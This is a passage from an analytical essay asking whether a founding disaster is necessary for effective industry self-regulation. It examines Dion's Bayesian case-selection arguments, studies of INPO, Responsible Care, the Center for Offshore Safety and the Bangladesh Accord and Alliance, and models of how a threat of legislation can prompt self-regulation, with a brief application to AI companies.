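Dion's defence holds only if the successes studied are a fair sample of all successes. In particular, the researcher must not have found them through the supposed cause. The usual list of industry bodies does not meet this condition, and a researcher can violate it without anyone noticing. Skocpol came to the French Revolution through her studies of political development in western Europe, and Dion points out that the literature on that subject emphasises crises of the state. If she wanted to show that revolutions require such crises, she was bound to find them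 in that literature. Someone who learns about industry bodies from reports on nuclear accidents and oil spills has the same problem.

### What five successes can establish

Suppose for the moment that the sample is fair. Dion calculates how many successes it takes to make a necessary condition believable, and the number is surprisingly small. His method is Bayesian, which means that he starts with a degree of belief in each hypothesis and revises it as cases come in. One hypothesis is that every effective body has a founding disaster. The rival is that a share q of them do. If both seem equally likely at first, then after n effective bodies that all had a disaster, the probability that the condition is necessary is:

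1 ÷ (1 + qⁿ)

If q is one half, one case raises the probability from 50 to 67 per cent. Four raise it to 94 per cent and five to more than 95 per cent, so by this standard five well-chosen examples would be enough for a confident conclusion.

But the number of cases needed depends on how common accidents are under the rival hypothesis. If 81 per cent of bodies would follow an accident anyway, as in the second row of the table, it takes 15 cases to reach 95 per cent. If the figure is 90 per cent, it takes nearly 30. Dion makes the same point about Skocpol's case, where he thinks the objection that is hard to overcome is that a brief search can find a crisis of the state almost anywhere.

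The formula also compares only two hypotheses. Five cases in a row with a founding disaster are good evidence against the hypothesis that only half of effective bodies have one. They are much weaker evidence against the hypothesis that 80 per cent do, because a run of five would then occur about a third of the time (0.8⁵).

It is more informative to ask how many exceptions could exist without showing up. Let p be the share of all effective bodies that had no founding disaster. The chance that five bodies drawn at random all had one is (1 − p)⁵. The largest p that keeps this chance at 5 per cent or more is:

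p = 1 − 0.05^(1/5) ≈ 0.45

All five successful bodies had a founding disaster, but at the 95 per cent confidence level the share of effective bodies without one could still be anywhere from zero to 45 per cent. Telling AI companies that it is useless to try self-regulation before an accident is justified only if that share is close to zero, and five cases cannot establish that. Lowering the upper limit to 10 per cent would take 29 cases, all with founding disasters.

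The limit of 45 per cent also assumes that fame did not affect which cases were chosen. In the invented example, writers are eight times as likely to cover a body founded after a disaster as one that was not. At those rates, finding a founding disaster in all five cases would be compatible with up to 87 per cent of effective bodies having had none. The rates are invented, but they show that a modest number of famous cases can be consistent with almost any share of effective bodies having had a founding disaster.

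The real list is weaker evidence than five fair draws would be. Two of the four bodies usually cited are from the nuclear industry. A third, the oil industry's Center for Offshore Safety, followed an accident after which a presidential panel studied INPO as a possible model, so it is not fully independent of INPO. It is also not yet clear that all four are effective, and only effective bodies can count as successes.

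### Conditions that are nearly always present

A necessary condition can be useless as advice. Dion's example is oxygen, without which nobody could hold a presidential election. He also mentions graduation ceremonies, which aren't necessary for a presidential election but precede every one because they take place every year.

The claim about disasters can fail in either of these ways if "disaster" is defined loosely. Almost every industry that handles dangerous materials has had a serious accident. If any such accident counts as a founding disaster, then almost all the effective bodies in these industries had one, and so did almost all the industries that never built a body. Even if a founding disaster were necessary in that sense, AI developers would probably have had one already, so the condition could not be a reason to wait.

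Dion describes how a claim of necessity gets into this state. The first researcher notices something unusual that several cases share, and the next unintentionally defines it so loosely that every case qualifies. Dion also warns of the opposite error, setting a standard so demanding that no case could meet it.

The definition of a disaster has to count feared harm to include Three Mile Island. But the broader the definition, the more common disasters become, and the less surprising it is that a body had one. The requirements about timing and the founders' stated reason narrow the definition. They have to apply equally to INPO and to any body offered as an exception.

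One way to test whether a necessary condition is trivial is to check how often it is present in cases where the outcome did not occur. Dion says this is not strictly part of testing necessity, since a necessary condition such as oxygen would fail the test, but he agrees that it can help persuade sceptics. If grave accidents are just as common in industries with no effective self-regulatory body, they might still be necessary for effective self-regulation, but they would explain little about why some industries succeeded.

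### Which failures count

To make that comparison, or to test the probability claim, a researcher needs industries that built no effective body, and there are many to choose from. Greetings-card makers, for example, have had no disaster and have no safety inspectorate, but few people would take this as evidence that disasters lead to inspectorates.

Mahoney and Goertz (2004), in *The Possibility Principle*, propose that researchers include a case without the outcome only if the outcome was possible there. A study of industry safety bodies would then leave out industries that have no serious danger to control or no means of acting together.

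The choice of accident-free industries for comparison can decide the result. Suppose that 20 dangerous industries had a serious accident and five of them built an effective self-regulatory body, a rate of 25 per cent, while three industries without an accident also built one. If the comparison includes only the 12 accident-free industries that were dangerous enough to need such a body, their rate is also 25 per cent, and accidents seem to make no difference. If it includes 300 accident-free industries of every kind, their rate is 1 per cent, and accidents seem to make an effective body 25 times as likely.

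The rule has a weakness when the dispute is about whether a disaster is necessary. Someone who believes that no industry can build an effective self-regulatory body without one could call the outcome impossible in every industry that had no disaster, and exclude them all. No evidence could then count against the theory. To avoid this, a researcher has to judge what was possible from other facts, such as how dangerous the industry was, how many firms it had and whether they already worked together on other matters.

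By this standard, the US nuclear industry between 1975 and 1979 is an excellent negative case, because its utilities clearly could have built a strong self-regulatory body. However, people study those years mainly because of what came next. If another industry had gone just as long without such a body and then built one without a disaster, few historians would have asked why it took so long.

Studying failures can also test an explanation of the successes. Mikkelsen (2017), in *Negative Case Selection*, argues that researchers should check whether the process they believe produced an outcome was also present where the outcome did not occur. If INPO exists because executives feared for a shared reputation, it matters whether executives elsewhere had the same fear and did nothing. Mikkelsen also holds that researchers who trace how events unfolded within a successful case can learn from it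 without comparing it to failures. The evidence from Peach Bottom about how INPO put pressure on a utility is therefore just as good whether INPO is typical or a famous exception, but INPO's fame makes it risky to assume that other effective bodies came about in the same way.

One effective body with no founding disaster refutes the claim that a disaster is necessary, however a researcher found it. Even a hundred effective bodies founded after disasters are weak evidence for that claim if nobody looked for effective bodies founded without one. The best place to look is among dangerous industries that had no grave accident, since the claim implies that none of them has an effective body. Dion also accepts this kind of test, because "no disaster, no effective body" is logically equivalent to "every effective body had a founding disaster". To test whether a disaster is sufficient, a researcher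 has to start from a list of grave accidents and follow each industry forward, including those whose new body achieved little.

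## Disaster-born bodies that stayed weak

Bhopal is the obvious test of whether a disaster is enough to produce effective self-regulation. It was far deadlier than Three Mile Island, and chemical executives concluded, as the nuclear utilities had, that one firm's accident could hurt them all. But while INPO sent inspectors to every nuclear plant, the American chemical industry's programme, Responsible Care, let firms assess their own compliance.

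Most US chemical firms never joined Responsible Care, so researchers can compare members with outsiders, which they cannot do for INPO. The results depend on whether a study measures pollution, accidents or share prices.

### What existed before the leak

Responsible Care began in Canada, and part of it is older than Bhopal. In 1983 the Canadian government commissioned a study in which 12 chemical industry leaders considered how far the state should regulate the industry. According to a timeline from the Chemistry Industry Association of Canada, the trade association's president, Jean Bélanger, asked member companies to sign a statement of guiding principles. The study came out in February 1984, ten months before the leak, and included the signed principles, which later became the basis of Responsible Care.

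The Chemical Institute of Canada traces earlier attempts to write such principles to the 1970s. It also mentions a near-disaster in 1979, when a train carrying chemicals derailed at Mississauga, Ontario, and more than 200,000 people had to leave their homes. The derailment fits the definition of a founding disaster poorly, because the principles came four years later and followed a government study of regulation, though someone who believes that every such body needs a founding disaster could still cite it.

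The Canadian dates partly support the claim that a disaster only affects timing, since the industry was already writing rules for itself before Bhopal. But at that point it had only a signed page of principles, not a working programme. The association launched Responsible Care under that name in 1985, according to the Chemistry Industry Association of Canada's *History of Responsible Care® Canada*. A panel of outside academics, environmentalists and community members first met in 1986, and its work contributed to six codes of practice. Bhopal may well explain why the industry developed its principles into a programme, even if it does not explain why the industry started writing rules.

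The American public already distrusted the chemical industry before the Bhopal leak. *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) cites polls in which 30 per cent of people viewed the industry favourably in 1980 and 40 per cent unfavourably. By 1990, 14 per cent viewed it favourably and 58 per cent unfavourably. The leak probably accounts for some of the increase in distrust.

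### Rules without inspectors

The Chemical Manufacturers Association, the US trade association now called the American Chemistry Council, adopted Responsible Care in 1988, though King and Lenox date the start to October 1989, when members ratified it. The association had about 180 member firms, which made most of the industry's output, and it required all of them to take part.

The programme had ten guiding principles and six codes, with more than 100 management practices between them. The codes prescribed practices but set no targets for results. The pollution code, for example, required "ongoing reduction of wastes and releases" without specifying an amount. A firm could comply by redesigning its production process, but King and Lenox note that it could also comply by using less paper in its offices.

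Each firm assessed its own progress once a year, and its chief executive signed the result, which no outsider had to check. The association's policy was to expel firms that persistently ignored the codes, but by the time of King and Lenox's study it had not expelled any for this. It had begun to contact slow members and offer help, an approach that one of its board members called a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The association was lenient partly because antitrust law often limits the penalties that competitors can impose on one another.

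Outside checks came much sooner in Canada, where external auditing began in 1993, according to *Measuring and Controlling Sustainability*. Auditors now visit every Canadian member every three years, and the association publishes each report, according to the Chemistry Industry Association of Canada (2023). *Third Party Certification and Self-Regulation* reports that third-party certification became mandatory for all participants in the United States only in 2005, more than 20 years after Bhopal. Both national programmes followed the same leak and had the same name, so something other than the disaster must explain why Canada's had outside checks so much earlier.

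The American programme also became stricter without another Bhopal. Barnett and King, in *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors* (2008), write that its leadership changed partly because several articles had suggested that it was not reducing pollution, and that the new leaders reportedly disciplined some lax members. If so, academic criticism may have done more for enforcement than Bhopal did. But the programme also came under pressure after the attacks of 11 September 2001, when the government and the public worried about terrorists attacking chemical plants.

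### Pollution

Firms choose whether to join Responsible Care, so members may have differed from other firms before the programme had any effect. Researchers call this self-selection. The difference that they observe is a sum:

observed gap = effect of the programme on members + gap that would have existed anyway

King and Lenox found that the firms that joined were larger, better known and more focused on chemicals. They also polluted more than firms of similar size in the same line of business. This difference could bias a comparison with non-members in either direction. The programme would look better than it is if dirtier firms had cheap improvements still to make, and worse if they had old plants that were expensive to clean up.

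Their data came from the Toxics Release Inventory, a federal register to which factories must report their emissions. They used reports for 1987 to 1996 from 3,606 plants owned by about 1,500 firms. Of those firms, 130 were in the programme in 1990 and 160 in 1996. They weighted 246 chemicals by toxicity, so a pound of arsenic counted for far more than a pound of rubbing alcohol. They then predicted each plant's emissions from its size and industry, and scored it by how far its actual emissions were above or below the prediction.

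Between 1990 and 1996, members' scores improved more slowly than those of non-members with similar characteristics. The gap was statistically significant but small: 0.045 points a year, when the standard deviation of firms' yearly changes was about 0.4. It was no longer significant when King and Lenox allowed for any permanent difference between firms, though this was a weak test because it relied only on the few firms that joined or left during those years. They conclude that the programme did not speed up members' improvement, but they are cautious about saying that it slowed it down.

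They also compared the years before and after the programme began. Until 1990, members of the trade association cut emissions at about the same rate as other firms. Afterwards, the yearly rate of reduction rose by about 11 percentage points among non-members and about 2 among members. This gap is harder to attribute to self-selection, because a fixed difference between the groups would also have appeared before 1990. The comparison would still mislead if members had made their easiest cuts just before the programme started, and the data include only three earlier years to check for this.

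The comparison may also be unfair to the programme because, as King and Lenox suggest, Responsible Care might have led campaigners and officials to look harder at the firms outside it. If so, the programme caused part of the improvement among non-members, but the method counts that improvement against it. The industry's total emissions, weighted by toxicity, fell by almost half over the period. A law passed after Bhopal had created the public register, so the disaster had affected non-members too.

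Gamper-Rabindran and Finger tackle self-selection more directly in *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?* They use instrumental variables, which here are facts about a firm that make it more likely to join Responsible Care but do not affect pollution at the plant under study. For example, if New Jersey rules force Dow Chemical to clean up a plant there, joining the programme costs Dow less, so its Louisiana plant is more likely to be in it too. But the New Jersey rules shouldn't change pollution from the Louisiana plant. They also use whether a firm had belonged to the trade association before Responsible Care existed, when members got lobbying and publicity without having to follow the codes.

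An early draft covered 2,735 plants from 1988 to 2001 and found no significant effect on pollution per employee. The estimate was consistent with anything from a 2 per cent reduction to a 12 per cent increase. In the version published in 2013, which covered 3,278 plants, joining raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9 per cent relative to equivalent plants that had not joined. Pollution across all the plants was falling by about 4 per cent a year, so joining would have offset roughly four years of that decline.

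King and Lenox suggest that a pollution code could increase pollution because membership works like insurance. Membership makes a poor performer look much like a good one and helps the firm claim after an accident that it was following accepted practice. A firm that feels safer from lawsuits and protests has less reason to spend money on cleaner equipment.

However, the instruments may be linked to pollution for reasons other than membership in Responsible Care. If strict rules in New Jersey lead Dow to move its dirtiest production to Louisiana, pollution there will rise, and the method will wrongly count the increase as an effect of the programme. Firms that joined the trade association early may also own older plants. The exact figure is doubtful too because the estimate changed from no significant effect to 15.9 per cent between versions. But neither version found a reduction, and neither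 did King and Lenox, so the programme probably did not reduce members' emissions by much before it had outside checks.

### Accidents

Bhopal was a sudden leak, not routine pollution, so accidents are a fairer test of whether the industry fixed what had gone wrong. The same two researchers, Finger and Gamper-Rabindran, studied accidents in a separate paper, *Does industry self-regulation reduce industrial accidents?* They combined accident records from the federal workplace safety agency with data on 2,963 plants owned by 1,867 firms between 1988 and 2001, and found 304 accidents in which at least one person died or three went to hospital.

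In the raw figures, members' plants had 1.59 accidents per 100 plants a year, compared with 1.12 at other plants. After correcting for self-selection, the researchers estimated that the programme had reduced accidents at members' plants by 2.99 per 100 plants a year, or 69 per cent, from the 4.31 expected without it.

The whole result depends on this correction, which turns a worse record into a much better one. It uses two equations, one for whether a firm joins and one for whether a plant has an accident, and allows unmeasured causes to affect both. The estimates suggest that firms with accident-prone plants were more likely to join. To separate this from the programme's effect, the researchers again needed something that encouraged firms to join without affecting accidents. They used the share of a firm's toxic emissions made up of pollutants on a federal hazardous air pollutant list.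 Firms already had to install equipment to control these, so Responsible Care's pollution code cost them little extra.

They argue that this equipment is unrelated to accidents because it burns or absorbs gases leaving a plant, and a different agency regulates workers' safety. This is plausible, but the listed pollutants include chlorine, phosgene and methyl isocyanate, the gas that leaked at Bhopal. From 1992, a separate federal safety rule required plants with large quantities of such chemicals to control the risk of leaks and explosions. If that rule made firms with many listed pollutants safer, the improvement attributed to Responsible Care might be due to the rule. But firms that handle more dangerous chemicals might also have more accidents, which would hide some of the programme's benefit.

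There are also signs that 69 per cent is too high. The effect is statistically significant only at the 10 per cent level, a lenient standard. The estimate implies that the programme prevented nearly 240 serious accidents at plants that actually had about 126. The researchers also analysed a narrower group of accidents, such as leaks and explosions, that were more closely related to the codes. They estimated that without the programme members would have had 6.70 of these per 100 plants a year, but only 4.31 serious accidents in total, which is impossible because the total includes the narrower group. The two figures come from separate models, and the contradiction shows how imprecise the estimates are.

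A simpler method, matching members' plants with other plants that had similar measured characteristics, gave a smaller reduction of 0.66 accidents per 100 plants a year. That would mean a fall from about 2.25 to 1.59, or nearly 30 per cent. Matching can't correct for unmeasured differences between plants, but it doesn't depend on the assumption about air pollutants. If unmeasured hazards made firms more likely to join, as the other model suggests, matching would understate the benefit.

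Finger and Gamper-Rabindran have a reasonable explanation for why a programme might reduce accidents but not pollution. Cutting pollution usually takes expensive equipment, and firms gained little from reducing emissions that the law did not restrict. Preventing accidents can be cheaper, because it depends a good deal on managers' attention, and it saves firms money on insurance and liability. Chief executives had to sign a yearly report, plants had to audit their own safety, and leading firms pressed laggards at regional meetings. These practices might have been enough to make executives pay attention to safety, even without an inspector.

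Outside certification does not seem to have improved Responsible Care much. Li, Khanna and Vidovic followed 1,136 plants inside and outside the programme from 1996 to 2010 in *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents*. They found no statistically significant difference between members and other firms in how their accident records changed after certification became mandatory in 2005. Serious accidents are rare, so the study could have missed a moderate effect. But it does not support the idea that Responsible Care needed only outside auditors to become effective.

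### Share prices

Barnett and King asked how much an accident at one chemical firm hurt the others. They took 92 accidents between 1980 and 2000 that had killed or injured someone, and followed the share prices of 735 firms with chemical operations. For each firm they calculated

abnormal return = actual return − (a + b × market return)

where a and b describe how the firm's shares had moved with the market over the previous year. They added up the abnormal returns over the five trading days after each accident, leaving out the firm that had caused it.

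Before Bhopal, an average accident cost other firms in the same line of business about 0.3 per cent of their share value. The loss rose to about 1.1 per cent between Bhopal and the start of the programme, then fell to almost nothing after the programme began. This is direct evidence that a disaster can make firms depend more on one another's conduct, which the nuclear case only suggested. The rise is less certain than the fall because only about 4 per cent of the observations come from before the leak.

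In 1989 the government also published the first figures from the Toxics Release Inventory, and investors may have become better at telling clean firms from dirty ones. Barnett and King tested whether memories of Bhopal were fading, but time since the leak did not explain the fall. They also found that the improvement was concentrated in accidents at member firms, which a general change in investors' knowledge would not easily explain. But firms inside the programme gained no more protection from these accidents than firms outside it, so members paid for a benefit that every chemical firm enjoyed.

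Barnett and King think a programme can protect an industry's reputation without making the industry cleaner. Members gave thousands of plant tours, and the trade association spent millions of dollars on advertising. It also improved its emergency centre, which put people dealing with a spill in touch with experts. Barnett and King quote a city manager who had toured an Exxon plant and no longer had his earlier fears. Whatever the plant was emitting, someone like him might see the next accident as bad luck rather than a sign that all chemical plants are dangerous. Overfishing is a different problem, because better public relations would not stop the fish from running out.

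It's also possible that investors were right to worry less. If Responsible Care did make members' plants safer, one accident was weaker evidence that another would follow. The pollution studies suggest that publicity reassured investors, but the accident study doesn't rule out better management as the reason.

According to the Australian Institute of Criminology, Responsible Care set out to reduce accidents and pollution and to build the industry's credibility. In the United States, it was weak for at least its first decade and seems not to have reduced pollution. It may have reduced serious accidents, perhaps by nearly a third, and it probably helped the industry's reputation. Bhopal was therefore not enough to produce a strong American body. Whether that body was effective depends on the accident study, and its result is too uncertain to settle the question.

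The success with investors is a problem for the idea that fear for a shared reputation makes firms behave well. If advertising and open days can calm the public, firms lose that reason to spend money on safety. A disaster will therefore change firms' behavior less when their industry can repair its reputation cheaply.

### Offshore oil

Oil executives had reason to fear for their industry's shared reputation long before Deepwater Horizon. Barnett and King quote an Amoco executive who complained, after the tanker Exxon Valdez spilled its cargo in Alaska in 1989, that his firm was "painted with the same brush" as Exxon. Rees found the same fear among nuclear executives. The oil industry adopted an environmental programme called STEP, which Gamper-Rabindran and Finger list beside INPO and Responsible Care, but for the next two decades it built nothing like INPO's inspectorate. If a notorious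 accident and a sense of shared fate were enough to produce a strong body, the industry should have had one by 2010.

After the Deepwater Horizon disaster killed 11 workers and caused the largest offshore oil spill in US history, the National Commission asked the industry to create a safety institute that would set demanding standards, check that companies met them and enforce them, in addition to government regulation. The Commission insisted that the institute be independent of the American Petroleum Institute, the industry's main trade association. The association lobbied for oil companies and had a record of opposing stricter safety rules, so the Commission did not think it could credibly police those companies.

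In 2011 the American Petroleum Institute set up the Center for Offshore Safety as part of the institute, separate from its lobbying staff. The Center focuses on safety management systems, the procedures a company uses to identify hazards, train staff and learn from mistakes. It accredits the outside firms that audit these systems, collects incident reports and shares the lessons with its members, mostly companies that work in deep water.

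This is more than Responsible Care required of American firms in the 1990s, because outsiders carry out the audits. But the Center has nothing like INPO's grades, and it is part of the organisation the Commission had specifically ruled out.

There is little evidence about whether the Center works. It publishes figures on injuries and other incidents, but its members supply them, and no one seems to have compared members with similar firms outside, as researchers did for Responsible Care. The comparison would be difficult because the federal government made safety management systems compulsory for every offshore operator in 2010 and later required outside audits. If accidents have fallen, the cause could be these rules, which nonmembers also had to follow.

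Spills as large as Deepwater Horizon's, like meltdowns, are so rare that a few years without one tell us little about whether the Center works. The Center is a poor example of a disaster producing strong self-regulation, since the industry declined to build the independent body it was asked for. But the lack of evidence that the Center works does not prove that it is ineffective.

### Bangladesh: one collapse, two bodies

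Comparing nuclear power, chemicals and oil is limited by the fact that the disasters differed as well as the industries. The clothing industry offers a closer comparison. On 24 April 2013, Rana Plaza, an eight-storey building full of garment factories near Dhaka in Bangladesh, collapsed and killed more than 1,100 people. Within three months, Western clothing companies had created two bodies to make their suppliers' factories safe.

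Most European brands that responded joined the Accord on Fire and Building Safety in Bangladesh, a contract between companies and trade unions. Most of the large North American retailers, including Walmart and Gap, refused to sign it and set up the Alliance for Bangladesh Worker Safety. Both bodies were meant to last five years and sent engineers to inspect factories for structural, electrical and fire hazards.

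| | Accord | Alliance |
|---|---|---|
| Companies | More than 200, mostly European | Fewer than 30, mostly North American |
| Factories | About 1,600 | About 700 |
| Who governed it | Equal numbers of companies and unions, with a neutral chair from the International Labour Organization | A board of company representatives and outside members; unions could only advise |
| Paying for repairs | Each company had to make sure its suppliers could afford them | Companies offered help with loans |
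| If a factory refused repairs | Companies had to stop buying from it | Companies had to stop buying from it |
| If a company broke its promises | Unions could take it to binding arbitration | The other companies could expel it |
| Repairs completed by 2018 | About 85 per cent | About 93 per cent |

In 2016, unions used the Accord to bring arbitration cases against two brands they accused of failing to get factories repaired on time. Both brands settled, one for $2.3 million. The Accord was a strong body because it gave unions this power over global companies. The Alliance dropped more than 150 factories, a serious penalty for a supplier, but workers had no comparable way to hold its member companies to their promises.

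Judging by the last row of the table, however, the Alliance, the looser body, did at least as well. These figures call for caution, partly because each body counted its own repairs. The Alliance also had fewer factories, and its figure is from the end of the year while the Accord's is from the spring. A few hundred factories supplied members of both bodies, so the Alliance could report repairs that the Accord had helped bring about.

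In 2016 the Worker Rights Consortium and other labour groups examined 175 of these shared factories. They found that the Alliance described most as on track even though the Accord's records showed dangerous faults still uncorrected after the deadline. These groups had helped create the Accord and were hardly neutral, but others could check their claims against the Accord's detailed public records.

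Both bodies probably made factories safer. Factories that supplied neither group of companies came under a government programme and completed far fewer repairs in the same years. Those factories were often smaller and poorer, so the comparison exaggerates the effect, but money alone is unlikely to explain such a large gap. A body with weak powers over its members, like the Alliance, can therefore still be effective, at least when the members have strong powers over their suppliers.

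The Accord is also an awkward example of industry self-regulation, because companies didn't regulate one another on their own. Unions helped write the rules, held half the votes and brought the cases against companies that fell behind. The Alliance is closer to self-regulation in the usual sense, but it was the weaker of the two bodies. That makes it harder to cite the Accord as evidence that a disaster can make an industry regulate itself.

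As with the Canadian chemical industry, much of the Accord's text was written before the disaster. Labour groups had negotiated a binding agreement on factory safety in Bangladesh, which would take effect once four companies had signed. By the autumn of 2012, only the owner of Calvin Klein and the German retailer Tchibo had signed. That November, a fire at the Tazreen factory killed more than 100 garment workers, and still no other company signed. After Rana Plaza, dozens of companies signed the agreement's successor, the Accord, within weeks.

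Tazreen was a grave accident, but it was not enough to get companies to act. Rana Plaza was, but it can't explain why European brands accepted a contract that unions could enforce while American retailers did not. The Americans said they feared lawsuits at home. European companies were more used to negotiating with unions, and campaigners had more influence over their customers.

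## The threat of legislation: confounder, intermediate step or substitute

Bhopal and Deepwater Horizon frightened executives much as Three Mile Island had, but neither led American firms to build a body as strong as INPO. Perhaps firms respond less to an accident than to the government action they expect. If so, the source of that expectation matters. An accident can create it, but it can also exist before the accident, and sometimes it arises without one.

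### Why the dates matter

In a hypothetical set of 80 industries, half have had a grave accident. Some of the 80 expect a costly law if they do nothing, and half of those build an effective self-regulatory body. Industries that expect no law never build one.

| | Expecting a law | Not expecting a law | Effective bodies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 industries with an accident | 30 | 10 | 15 |
| 40 industries without an accident | 10 | 30 | 5 |

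Industries that had an accident are three times as likely to have an effective self-regulatory body as those that did not. But among industries expecting a law, half have such a body, whether or not they had an accident.

The right comparison depends on what happened first. If the accidents created the extra threats, the threat is an intermediate step, and the accidents tripled the number of effective bodies. If the public was already hostile to most of the industries in the top row, that hostility is a confounder, and the accidents may have had no effect. Both cases produce the same table, so only the dates of the events can distinguish them.

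In both stories, five industries build an effective body because of a threat that no accident caused, so the threat substitutes for a disaster. Such threats are common in practice, and one of them led to video-game ratings. *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare* (Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett, 1998) quotes the technical director of the American home appliance makers' association, who thought that any industry as conspicuous as his always faced the threat of regulation and that "the only way to avoid government regulation is to move faster than the government".

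### Nuclear power before the accident

The American nuclear industry had many opponents before the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979. In 1976 Californians voted on a measure that could have shut the state's reactors, and six other states voted on similar ones. All seven failed, but California's legislature blocked new reactors until there was an approved way to dispose of their waste. In 1977 police arrested more than 1,400 protesters at the site of a planned plant at Seabrook, New Hampshire. *The China Syndrome*, a film about a near-meltdown and a cover-up, opened 12 days before the accident.

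This hostility was a confounder only if it made people more likely to see the accident as a disaster and also pushed the utilities towards self-regulation by a separate route.

Distrust of the nuclear industry probably made the accident at Three Mile Island more frightening. In 1966 some of the fuel melted in Fermi 1, a reactor near Detroit, and nobody was hurt. That accident caused little public alarm at the time and led to no industry inspectorate. The comparison is rough, because far more fuel melted at Three Mile Island and the governor advised pregnant women and young children to leave the area. Still, Three Mile Island injured no one, and it would surely have frightened people less if the country had trusted the industry.

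Utilities helped pay for the campaigns against the ballot measures, but they didn't start inspecting one another or act on experts' worries about their operators. According to the NRC, an adviser named Remick had found before the accident that too many operators were learning by rote and too many courses were taught by indifferent training coordinators.

The hostility of the 1970s lasted for several years without producing a body like INPO, so it looks more like a moderator than a confounder, meaning that it made the accident's effect larger. This doesn't show that political threats have no effect without an accident, because self-regulation could do little about the kind of threat the industry faced in 1976.

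### When a self-regulatory body pays for itself

Let p₀ be the chance of a costly law if an industry does nothing, and p₁ the chance if it creates a self-regulatory body. Let L be what the law would cost the industry and C what the body costs. If firms care only about money, and only about the law, the body is worth creating when

(p₀ − p₁) × L > C

Suppose that the law would cost $10 billion, the body would cost $600 million, and creating it would halve the chance of the law.

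| Chance of a law without the body | Chance with the body | Expected saving | Saving minus cost of the body |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 2.5% | $250 million | −$350 million |
| 12% | 6% | $600 million | 0 |
| 50% | 25% | $2.5 billion | $1.9 billion |

An accident that raised the chance of a law from 5 to 50 per cent would turn self-regulation from a bad investment into a very good one. But an election or a determined committee chairman could do the same, because the formula includes the size of the threat but not its cause. If the law is certain to come whatever the industry does, p₀ and p₁ are both 1, so self-regulation saves nothing and the industry has wasted $600 million.

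The utilities' position in 1976 was close to that last case. A ban on reactors would have been ruinous, so L was very large. But inspecting one another's control rooms would probably not have won over people who wanted no reactors at all, so p₀ − p₁ was close to zero. After Three Mile Island, much of the criticism concerned problems that an industry body could address, such as badly trained operators and lessons that nobody had passed on.

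In 1998 Kathleen Segerson and Thomas Miceli modelled a regulator and a polluter negotiating a voluntary clean-up under the threat of a law. In their model, the amount of clean-up the polluter agrees to depends on how likely the law is and which side has more bargaining power. A weak threat can therefore produce an agreement that leaves the environment worse off than the law would have.

The formula also treats the industry as one firm. Suppose that ten equal firms share the costs and savings under the 50 per cent threat. Each pays $60 million and saves $250 million, but a firm can free-ride by staying out and keeping the saving without paying, provided that the others go ahead. Lenox cites work by Segerson and Dawson suggesting that self-regulation can succeed despite this problem. A firm that believes the whole effort will collapse without it does better to join, because staying out would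 save it $60 million but lose it $250 million.

### Giving the public just enough

Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett explain why self-regulation might lower the chance of a law. Their model has three stages. First, firms decide how much pollution to cut voluntarily. The public then sees the cuts and decides whether to organise and lobby for a law, which firms then lobby against. Finally, the firms produce and sell under whatever rules result.

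The public has to spend time and money to get a law passed. Suppose that a strict law would be worth 100 to the public and that getting it passed would cost 30. If firms voluntarily provide cuts worth 50, the law would add another 50, so the public will fight for it. If they provide cuts worth 70, the law would add only 30, which no longer exceeds the cost of passing it, so the firms avoid the law by providing 70% of its benefit.

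In this model, a stronger threat produces more self-regulation only up to a point. If organising is very expensive, the public will not lobby for regulation and firms needn't do anything. As organising becomes cheaper, firms have to self-regulate more to prevent that lobbying. If it becomes cheap enough, satisfying the public may cost firms more than fighting and being regulated, so they stop trying to prevent it. Maxwell and colleagues therefore warn that governments which pay for consumer groups' lobbying could get less self-regulation.

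They argue that the public usually gains when firms head off a law in this way, because it gets cleaner air without a political fight. But the air may still be dirtier than under the law. Their argument also assumes that the public can see how much pollution the industry emits and that firms cannot reverse their cuts later. Reversal may be hard when a firm has installed a new filter, but an industry body can quietly cut its inspectors' budget once legislators have lost interest.

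This makes it harder to judge whether a body is effective, because without the body there might have been a law. Suppose an industry would cause harm of 100 with neither a law nor a body, 70 with only the body, and 40 with the law. As before, creating the body halves the chance of the law.

- If the chance of a law would have been 50 per cent, expected harm is 70 without the body and 62.5 with it.
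- If the chance would have been 90 per cent, expected harm is 46 without the body and 56.5 with it.

In the second case, members behave better than firms with no rules, but the body does more harm than good because it mostly replaces a stricter law. The industry also has more to gain from creating the body in this case. A threat of legislation strong enough to make firms organise can therefore be strong enough that self-regulation leaves the public worse off than the law would have.

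### Toxic chemicals in American states

Maxwell and colleagues tested their prediction that firms cut pollution more when the threat of regulation is greater. They used the federal register of toxic emissions to track 17 chemicals, which they describe as unregulated at the time. Total emissions of these chemicals fell by 40 per cent from 1987 to 1992. They measured the threat in each state by counting members of two large environmental groups, the Sierra Club and the Natural Resources Defense Council. A campaign for a new law should be easier to organise where many people already belong to such groups.

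The average state had about 2.2 members per thousand residents. One more member per thousand was associated with a fall in emissions relative to the value of the industries' output, equal to about 5 per cent of the average. The result was statistically significant at the 5 per cent level, and the journal version that Maxwell and colleagues published in 2000 reports the same main finding.

These comparisons are useful because the Bhopal leak was common to every state, so memories of it can't easily explain why firms cut their emissions further in one state than in another. The pattern suggests that the threat of legislation can vary, and have an effect, without a new disaster each time. Bhopal still had some influence, however, since the leak had led to the law that created the register, and publishing the figures made it easier for campaigners everywhere to find out who was polluting.

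Pollution in a state might also lead more people to join environmental groups. The researchers tried to correct for this by predicting membership partly from how many residents had degrees and how many had voted Republican in 1988. The correction works only if education and voting affect emissions solely through the threat of regulation. That's doubtful, because educated, Democratic-leaning states may have newer factories or stricter inspectors, and their residents may boycott polluters or sue them.

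The effect is also small compared with the general decline in emissions, which was about 9 per cent of the average level each year after allowing for membership and the other factors. Maxwell and colleagues think the register increased the threat nearly everywhere and so explains part of that decline. They point out that emission rates converged in every state except Montana, which a copper company had dominated for decades. They suspect campaigners there still found it too hard to organise. One state is weak evidence for their explanation of the decline. They also had no figures from before the register, so they could not check whether emissions had already been falling.

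In 1991 the US Environmental Protection Agency asked companies to cut their emissions of 17 chemicals by a third by 1992 and by half by 1995. It offered them good publicity and some technical help, and did not penalise those that refused. From 1991 to 1994 emissions of these chemicals fell by 42 per cent, compared with 22 per cent for the others on the register. Companies may have made the larger cuts because they read the request as a warning that regulation would follow, but the agency may also have picked chemicals that were easier to cut.

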